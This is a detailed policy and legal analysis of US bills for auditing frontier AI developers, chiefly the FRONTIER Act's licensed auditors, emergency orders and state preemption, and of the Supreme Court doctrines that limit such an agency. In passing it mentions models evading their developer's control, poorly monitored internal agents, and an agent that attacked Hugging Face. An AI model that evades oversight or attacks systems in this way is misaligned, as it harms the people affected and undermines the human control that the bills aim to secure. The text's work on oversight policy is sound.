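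Many advocates do not say which agency should audit AI systems. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent the Senate's leaders a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published. The coalition said that government must set binding standards and that audits must be mandatory and independent, and it asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal rules. It did not name an agency. Leaving the agency out makes a coalition easier to hold together, but the choice affects what an auditor can do. Reviews by the NSA and by an independent licensing body could both be mandatory, but the public would learn far more from the licensing body's.

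The main argument against a new agency is that it would take too long to set up. Congress would have to agree on its structure and funding, the president would have to nominate leaders, and the agency would have to find secure buildings and compete with AI companies for staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later. S. 2938 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its program. A new agency would also still have to coordinate with existing departments, because it would need nuclear secrets from the Energy Department and help from others on biology and hacking.

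Putting a regulator in an existing department does not guarantee speed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place its regulator in Commerce, would delay most of its measures for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the bill's biggest problem. Two of its three sponsors are Jacobs and Maloy, who had turned to the Energy Department for nuclear testing in July. By December 2026, the three leading frontier AI bills all contained the same compromise, a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

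## Proposals for the Commerce Department: direct review and licensed private auditors

The Commerce Department could review each powerful AI model itself, as a Senate bill proposed in 2024, or license and supervise private auditors, as two House proposals suggested in 2026. Direct review requires a larger technical staff in government, but under licensing, officials depend on what the auditors find and choose to report.

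### The 2024 plan for a review office

Romney and four colleagues introduced the Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety would have run its review office. Eight named agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules.

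The office would have designed a test limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test would compare a model with a baseline of what a person could do without access to such a model. Before releasing a model, the developer would run the test itself and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review, demand more material, and grade the results against a standard rubric within 90 days. If the safeguards were too weak, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release.

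The senators' earlier framework had called for a licence, which the bill replaced with a veto. The difference would matter most if the office fell behind, because under a licensing rule a developer can't release a model until it has been reviewed. The bill made reviews optional and didn't clearly stop a developer from releasing a model during a review, although the Commerce secretary could have set timelines by regulation.

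Developers of prohibited models could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to 10 years in prison, and other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office.

Even under this design, officials would mostly have graded tests that the developers ran. The demand for more material was the main protection against flattering results. The bill did not mention inspections of premises, and it did not cover models that a company used only internally. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, welcomed it on behalf of the advocacy group ARI as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. But the bill barred the Under Secretary from requiring developers to use the test for any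 risk beyond the five it listed, so they could have been required to test for misalignment only where it took the form of one of those risks.

The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill lapsed, and Romney left the Senate in January. AGORA's summary lists it as defunct.

### From a law for CAISI to licensed auditors

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, proposed in February by Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, would give Commerce a much milder role. It would write CAISI into law, so a Commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center alone, but it expressly gives the center's director no new enforcement authority. CAISI would assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies volunteered, and it would write voluntary best practices. Only CAISI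 and the company concerned could see material the company had marked confidential, so CAISI could not pass worrying evidence from that material to an agency that could act on it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on June 4. Under the draft, CAISI would license and supervise auditors known as IVOs. Each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to hire an IVO, which would report twice a year on whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

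One clause of the draft could have undermined this system. It barred governments from regulating a company using information that the company had given CAISI under the center's listed duties, which included running the audit system. Read literally, the clause would have protected much of what a developer told CAISI after a bad audit, even though the draft also directed CAISI to refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement.

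On July 23 Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill kept the licensed auditors but changed most of the arrangements around them.

| | 2024 Act | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Under Secretary for AI Safety, with Senate confirmation | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce secretary appoints |
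| Who checks developers | Officials, from tests the developer runs | IVOs | IVOs for the largest developers, plus yearly audits by firms that need no licence |
| Power to stop a model | Ban on release | None for Commerce | Emergency orders |
| Auditor's warning of imminent danger | No private auditors | To the attorney general within 7 days | To the Commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| Money | $50 million | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | Registration fees only |
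| State laws | No preemption | Displaces laws aimed at model development | Displaces laws on three subjects |
| Expiry | None | After three years | None |

The July bill also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, from 15 days to 72 hours. It would require developers to publish redacted audit reports, while the June draft would have given the public only CAISI's summaries of findings across companies. But it dropped the draft's whistleblower protection, which would have entitled employees punished for reporting a violation to reinstatement and double back pay. Dropping that protection could weaken the audits, because employees often know which files an outside auditor should ask for.

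### The three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act places duties on developers according to their size, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below it. The Act counts a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
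| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Keep an IVO under contract for continuing assessment |

All three tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain actions by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

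A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but had only $40 million in revenue could therefore stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or audit. Such a laboratory could be as dangerous as a company with a popular product.

The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years and may raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them.

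### The compliance audit and the IVO assessment

In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework, explains any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the necessary records, systems and staff, but it may require the auditor to read files on its premises without taking notes.

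The bill directs Commerce to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so that companies can't pass with a weak one. It also requires very large developers to have an IVO assess whether their framework, management and safeguards are adequate. The assessment covers models in internal use as well as those on sale. The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least once every six months.

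The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO would in effect compare two expected values. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss would be $100 million a year, so the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth several billion dollars. Many people would consider a 1 in 1,000 chance far too high. The bill sets no upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe and no method for valuing benefits. Commerce could, however, narrow the auditors' discretion when it writes minimum requirements for assessments.

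To get a licence, an applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The plan would also name subcontractors and give the staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of outside experts could advise, but judging whether a new test for dangerous abilities works takes much of the same knowledge as running it, so licensing private auditors would reduce Commerce's workload more than its need for expertise.

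The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on grounds including lost independence, obsolete methods, and departures from the plan that materially impair the auditor's work. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. Under the June draft, an auditor could have lost its licence this way even if its client had ignored its warnings. The July bill makes an exception for an IVO that identified the failure and recommended adequate repairs that the developer did not make, which gives auditors a strong reason to report problems in writing.

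The bill protects IVOs almost completely from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused it. An IVO that followed its legal obligations could not lose such a case. A company that lost $2 billion because an IVO missed an obvious flaw could not recover any of that money from the IVO.

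The argument for immunity is that without it, few firms might accept the work, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditing firm. But immunity also removes the threat of lawsuits against careless auditors. The bill also sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misleads the government in a report. The main penalty would be losing its licence, which only Commerce could revoke.

### One assessment from day 0 to day 30

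Consider a developer with $12 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over 36 months. It exceeds both limits for a very large developer, so it must retain an IVO. Suppose the IVO finds that the company monitors AI agents too loosely on its own network and recommends tighter controls. The FRONTIER Act sets the latest date for each step that follows:

- On day 0 the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold back a bad one.
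- By day 14 the developer tells the IVO in writing which of the recommended repairs it has made or intends to make, and how.
- By day 21, if the developer used its full 14 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By day 30 the developer files a report with the Under Secretary that includes its safety framework, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment by then.

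The bill penalizes a developer for failing to file, refusing access or making a material misrepresentation, but there is no automatic penalty if the IVO considers the repairs inadequate on day 21. The bill does not expressly require developers to carry out an auditor's recommendations. Commerce could add that requirement, because its regulations must describe when corrective action is mandatory. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check the repairs.

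The fines would have limited force against a company of this size. They are capped at $1 million a day per violation, while spending $30 billion on AI over 36 months averages about $27 million a day. Publication might put more pressure on the developer, since customers and investors could read that its own auditor considered its safeguards too weak. The developer can redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, security and its methods of preventing risk, but the Under Secretary can review any redaction that officials consider too broad.

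New information can start a faster process. An IVO that decides its earlier approval is no longer valid must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion. The developer's response must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days.

### Emergency orders

If the loosely monitored agents posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, but could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use without the Under Secretary's agreement.

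The first step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

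The secretary could replace the order, while it is still in effect, with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Congress would get notice of each order within three days, and the secretary would publish final orders with redactions.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days without an ordinary court hearing. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear challenges to final orders and could overturn one that was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing a lawsuit would not automatically suspend an order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to up to 10 years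 in prison.

This section of the bill would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June 2026, Commerce could not have relied on that ground for its export-control letter to Anthropic without following the new procedure. It might still have cited a different reason, such as access by foreign militaries. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, would conflict with this section unless Congress expressly reconciled the two.

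### What Commerce could examine and what it could spend

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO has the right of access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems. Commerce has no examination power of its own, so its officials cannot enter a laboratory, question an engineer or run their own tests on a model. The Under Secretary can demand the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials, and can require another assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding. The developer and the IVO must keep those materials for at least five years.

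Commerce's knowledge would therefore depend on what the auditor looked at and kept. If an IVO never asked for the logs of an internal AI agent, those logs would not be among its supporting materials. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment, but would first need a reason to suspect something was missing. An incident report might provide one, since both developers and members of the public can file them. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might also provide one, although developers write those themselves.

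The gap matters most in an emergency. If Commerce has published methods relevant to the danger, the secretary must use them in a technical assessment before making a full finding. The bill doesn't require the developer to give Commerce the model for this assessment. CAISI might already have access to the model under one of its voluntary agreements, but the bill doesn't mention CAISI or its relationship to the new Under Secretary.

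The July bill also authorizes no money for this work, and its fees may cover only the cost of registering large developers. The June draft would have authorized $300 million over three years and let CAISI charge auditors and large developers for its costs. Under the July bill, Commerce would have to use its existing budget to write the rules, license the auditors, read their reports and prepare emergency cases, unless Congress appropriated money separately.

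### The auditor's client and paymaster

Under both House proposals, the developer chooses and pays its IVO. An auditor that wants to keep a client has reason to be lenient, and with so few very large developers, losing one could cost an IVO much of its income. A later section describes experiments that tested whether changing who pays auditors makes them more honest.

The sponsors rely on licensing rules to keep the IVOs independent. Commerce must write conflict-of-interest requirements, IVOs must disclose their funding, and an IVO that is no longer independent loses its licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were independent and numerous enough. These safeguards depend heavily on regulations that nobody has written. The bill itself forbids payment based on results only for the yearly compliance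 audit, and leaves that rule to Commerce for the more important IVO assessment.

Commerce could assign auditors to developers, or collect the fees and pay the auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act does neither, and it doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. Its best check on a lenient IVO is probably the power to order an extra assessment, because the wording seems to let the Under Secretary give that work to a different licensed auditor.

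### Preemption of state laws

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop and test AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release. The headline overstates the freeze. The draft exempted state laws of general application and any law on what happens once a model is in use, so most ordinary consumer protection would have survived.

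The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" leaves room for dispute over whether existing laws would survive. The audit requirement that Illinois legislators passed in May 2026 clearly falls within the second area.

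The bill would displace state law as soon as it took effect, but the first compliance auditors need not start work for a year. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on clients. Even if Commerce wrote its rules in 180 days and issued a licence the same day, a very large developer could wait about 18 months after enactment to hire an IVO, and the first report could come six months after that. If Commerce never licensed an auditor, the duty would never begin, and the states would still be unable to fill the gap.

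Supporters want to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State attorneys general could sign up to receive safety reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. State legislatures could not set a higher standard, although the consumer and safety coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September had asked that they be free to do so.

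### Too weak or too heavy

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the original plan would not do enough to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill partly addresses that criticism with emergency orders and faster reporting. It still lets a developer release a model without approval, whereas the 2024 office could have prohibited the release.

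After an agent running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The existing text would cover such an incident mainly after it happened, through a report to Commerce, or if an IVO had already noticed weak controls on internal testing.

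Other critics worry that mandatory rules would slow American companies. The sponsors reply that the bill leaves small developers largely alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and described the targets as a handful of companies. The thresholds support that claim, since even the yearly audit applies only to a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. It is harder to call the emergency powers a light burden, because a mistaken order could keep a major product off the market for weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

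OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for national rules before the bill existed. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. In June 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a ten-year freeze on state laws and proposed a federal transparency standard that could later replace them. The FRONTIER Act would give both companies a national standard, but it would also require outside audits, which neither proposal included. Both companies have since signed the White House Accord, which does not legally require such audits.

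House Speaker Mike Johnson has been wary of new AI rules, and President Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. But the administration no longer opposes outside auditing as such, since its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external auditors. These auditors would have no statutory right of access and no duty to warn Commerce of an imminent danger, so the administration's demand is not a substitute for the bill. It could, however, encourage the formation of some of the firms that Commerce would later license.

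### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and in September it was still pending in Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Subramanyam had been pushing for a committee session that month to amend the bill and vote on it.

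It competed with dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. On September 15, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on regulation was likely soon. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

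By early December 2026 Congress had enacted no law on federal audits of frontier developers. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Those bills include the FRONTIER Act, the Senate bill to put CAISI into law, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for the Energy Department, the ATOMIC Act, Warner's NSA bill, the American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Their sponsors can reintroduce them under new numbers, but the committees would have to start over. The Great American AI Act and the SAFE AI Act are still discussion drafts, so their drafters can revise them freely before introducing them in the new Congress.

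## What the courts allow an auditing agency to do

Members of Congress who rewrite these bills in 2027 will have to follow Supreme Court decisions on inspections, trade secrets, speech, private regulators, agency structure and penalties. None of those decisions rules out a federal audit of AI developers. They mostly affect procedure, including whether a company can go before a judge before it opens its files, who may impose a fine, and who can dismiss the regulator. No court has applied them to a federal law on frontier models, so their effect on S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act can only be predicted, even where the rule is settled.

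### Searches of premises and records

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector without a warrant tried to enter the non-public part of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho, and the owner refused. A statute authorized the inspection, but the Supreme Court held that the agency needed a warrant if the owner refused entry.

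Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing if it can show a judge that it chose the company under a neutral plan. A plan to audit every frontier developer once a year would very likely qualify.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know when they enter the business that inspectors will come. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen vehicles and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

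- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work if inspectors had to get warrants, for instance because owners could hide the evidence.
- The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. A city ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand and arrest an owner who refused. The Court said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

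AI development probably wouldn't qualify for the exception today, because it has no tradition of federal inspection and CAISI's testing is voluntary. The best counterargument is the mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court said that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, since a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. A court might extend the exception to frontier developers if Congress first built a detailed system of licences and regular inspections, but an agency would be unwise to count on that for its first visit.

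Administrative subpoenas, which are written demands for documents or testimony that an agency issues without asking a judge, avoid most of the problem. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. If a company refuses, the agency generally has to ask a court to order compliance. The company can object there, which gives it the opportunity for neutral review that *Patel* requires before the government punishes a refusal.

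S. 2938 does not clearly let developers get a judge's review before they are penalized for refusing a demand. Section 4 makes developers hand over code, training data and weights "on request", with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of refusal. A developer that refused for 60 days while seeking a judge's opinion, and lost, would owe at least $60 million. The situation differs from *Patel*, where the hotel owners faced arrest, because a court might well have to approve the fine here. But Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence that suspends the fines while a judge considers an objection.

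Section 5(n) of the FRONTIER Act requires developers to give Commerce the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials on request. This resembles the Los Angeles ordinance, but the bill doesn't include section 5(n) in its list of violations that carry daily fines. The attorney general would therefore have to sue for an injunction, and a judge would hear the case before the developer faced a penalty. The drafters may not have intended this, but it probably protects the clause in court.

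Refusing to give an IVO access under section 5(e) carries the daily fine. Congress could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by using a private auditor instead of an official. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

### Trade secrets and model weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they could sell a product. Monsanto objected that the agency could publish the company's data and use them to judge competitors' applications.

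Whether the government had taken the company's property depended largely on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law explicitly allowed the disputed uses, and the Court held that a company submitting data on those terms had accepted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides.

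A frontier model's weights are worth far more to its developer than a file of safety data, but the Energy Department could probably test them in a secure room and then destroy its copy without committing a taking under the Constitution, because the developer would still have its secret. A taking claim would be much stronger if the department shared the weights with another company or used them in its own AI projects. S. 2938 does not prohibit either.

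The government would argue that the developer had accepted the terms in return for permission to deploy, as Monsanto did after 1978. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens that argument. A federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the government defended this as a condition of selling raisins. The Court held that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. The result for AI could depend on whether judges consider a frontier model hazardous, as pesticides are.

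A developer that won its case would normally get money rather than an order stopping the tests. The audit could therefore go ahead, but careless use of the weights might cost the government billions of dollars.

The FRONTIER Act handles secrecy better because section 5(r) exempts assessment reports and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets the public request government records. Under *Monsanto*'s reasoning, that assurance would strengthen a developer's claim to compensation if a later Congress decided to publish old reports. The exemption doesn't mention state open-records laws, although state attorneys general could sign up to receive the auditors' reports.

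### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. A developer could object that the government is forcing it to speak on a contested subject in a way that might frighten customers. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech with particular content, and few laws survive it.

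Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, support the objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children, because the reports required opinions about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled similarly on a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

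Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A statement that a model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks fits that description well, but a statement that the remaining danger is acceptable is closer to an opinion.

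Section 4(d) is easier to defend because developers report on assessments made under their own frameworks, so the government does not dictate the wording. The requirement to report test results would probably survive a challenge, but the requirement to report a developer's judgments about catastrophic risk is less secure. Requirements to report only to an agency are safer still. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's challenge to a duty to file information confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The FRONTIER Act's requirement for confidential incident reports could therefore stand even if a court struck down part of section 4(d).

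S. 2938's deployment ban raises a separate free-speech question because it also covers open-source releases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read as text. If it does, a developer could challenge the ban as a restraint on publication, and the government would reply that it is regulating what the software does.

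### Private auditors and the horseracing cases

Congress may use private bodies to help carry out a law, but it may not give them governmental power without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this rule to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which large producers and miners' representatives could set wages and hours for everyone else in their districts. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a system in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

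The Court applied the rule leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company prepares the figures behind a charge on telephone carriers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge. Opponents complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court upheld the system because the company's recommendations could not take effect without the FCC's approval, even if the FCC readily approved them.

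Enforcement by private bodies is more controversial. In 2020 Congress authorized a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to develop national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. The Authority also investigates violations, imposes fines and sues in federal court. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. The Fifth Circuit held the law unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress amended it. The court then struck down the enforcement provisions, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

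In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit reissued its decision. It explained that the telephone case made no difference because the Authority did not need the FTC's permission to open an investigation or bring a charge, even though the FTC could reverse a penalty afterwards. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. It reasoned that any penalty the Authority imposed was open to federal review, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get its approval before any enforcement action.

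Three states took the Sixth Circuit's ruling to the Supreme Court in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), and the federal government asked the justices to review the Fifth Circuit's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026.

IVOs would have much less power than the Horseracing Authority, because under the FRONTIER Act only public officials could sue for fines or suspend a model. This arrangement fits *Consumers' Research* well and would probably survive a challenge in the Sixth Circuit.

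The Fifth Circuit is less predictable, because it listed searching for evidence among the functions that belong to the executive branch, and a daily fine backs an IVO's demand for records under section 5(e). The government could answer that the developer hires the IVO and that officials control any penalty. The legal risk would grow if Commerce used its rulemaking power to make every IVO recommendation automatically binding. Requiring an official to approve each mandatory repair would reduce that risk.

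Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. Even if courts accept this, the requirement would threaten a single national auditor created by statute more than a market of licensed IVOs. Courts now define an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority, whereas an IVO's partners hold their positions under private contracts.

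### Who can dismiss the regulator

Supporters of a new AI agency often want it to be independent of the president. The usual method was to let the president dismiss an agency's leaders only for misconduct or neglect, but *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) limited that method. The board oversees the private firms that audit public companies, and its members had two layers of protection from dismissal by the president. Only the SEC could dismiss them, and only for serious cause, while the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court removed the board members' protection and left the board in place.

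In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court went much further and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the decision that had supported independent commissions. President Trump had fired two Democratic FTC commissioners in March 2025 without alleging the "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance" that the statute required. The justices held, six to three, that this restriction on removal violated the separation of powers.

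Congress therefore can't give a new AI regulator the removal protection the FTC once had if the regulator exercises executive power. The Court did not fully define executive power, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that it includes issuing rules on private conduct, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name. An agency that could demand a developer's files and punish a refusal would almost certainly be exercising executive power. A testing center that published research and tested systems only by agreement might not be, although no court has decided that.

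The Federal Reserve remains an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protections for the Fed's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". An AI regulator has no comparable history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case.

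These decisions weaken one of the main arguments for a new agency, because a president could dismiss its head over an unwelcome audit almost as easily as they could dismiss a Commerce official. Congress can still make interference harder by requiring Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or votes from both parties for major decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules can also slow an agency or stop it from acting, which would be a serious problem in an emergency involving a model.

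The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent agency. Under section 2(21), the Commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows this only for "inferior officers", who work under a superior. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a health task force were inferior officers because the health secretary could dismiss them and review their recommendations. The Commerce secretary could presumably dismiss the Under Secretary, since the power to appoint normally includes the power to remove. The bill is less clear about whether the secretary could overrule the Under Secretary's regulations and licensing decisions. Adding a sentence to confirm that power would make the appointment less open to legal challenge.

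Congress might instead try to protect the Under Secretary from dismissal. Older decisions allowed some protections for inferior officers, but *Slaughter* left it uncertain whether those protections will survive.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The SEC fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 for securities fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury because the SEC was seeking a money penalty for conduct much like common-law fraud.

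The Court limited that decision in June 2026, as Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The FCC had ordered telephone carriers to pay penalties without a jury. The justices upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, partly because the statute gave the carriers a right to a jury before the government could collect, according to Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit*. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) says that an agency may find a violation and calculate a penalty itself if the company owes nothing until a jury has heard the case from the beginning. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the carriers had paid because they believed in good faith that the orders were binding.

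The FRONTIER Act's fines are consistent with these decisions. Sections 4(j) and 5(p) require the US attorney general or a state attorney general to sue to collect them, so a developer could ask for a jury in federal court. *Jarkesy* wouldn't require a jury before the secretary issued an emergency order to suspend a model, because such an order is not a money penalty.

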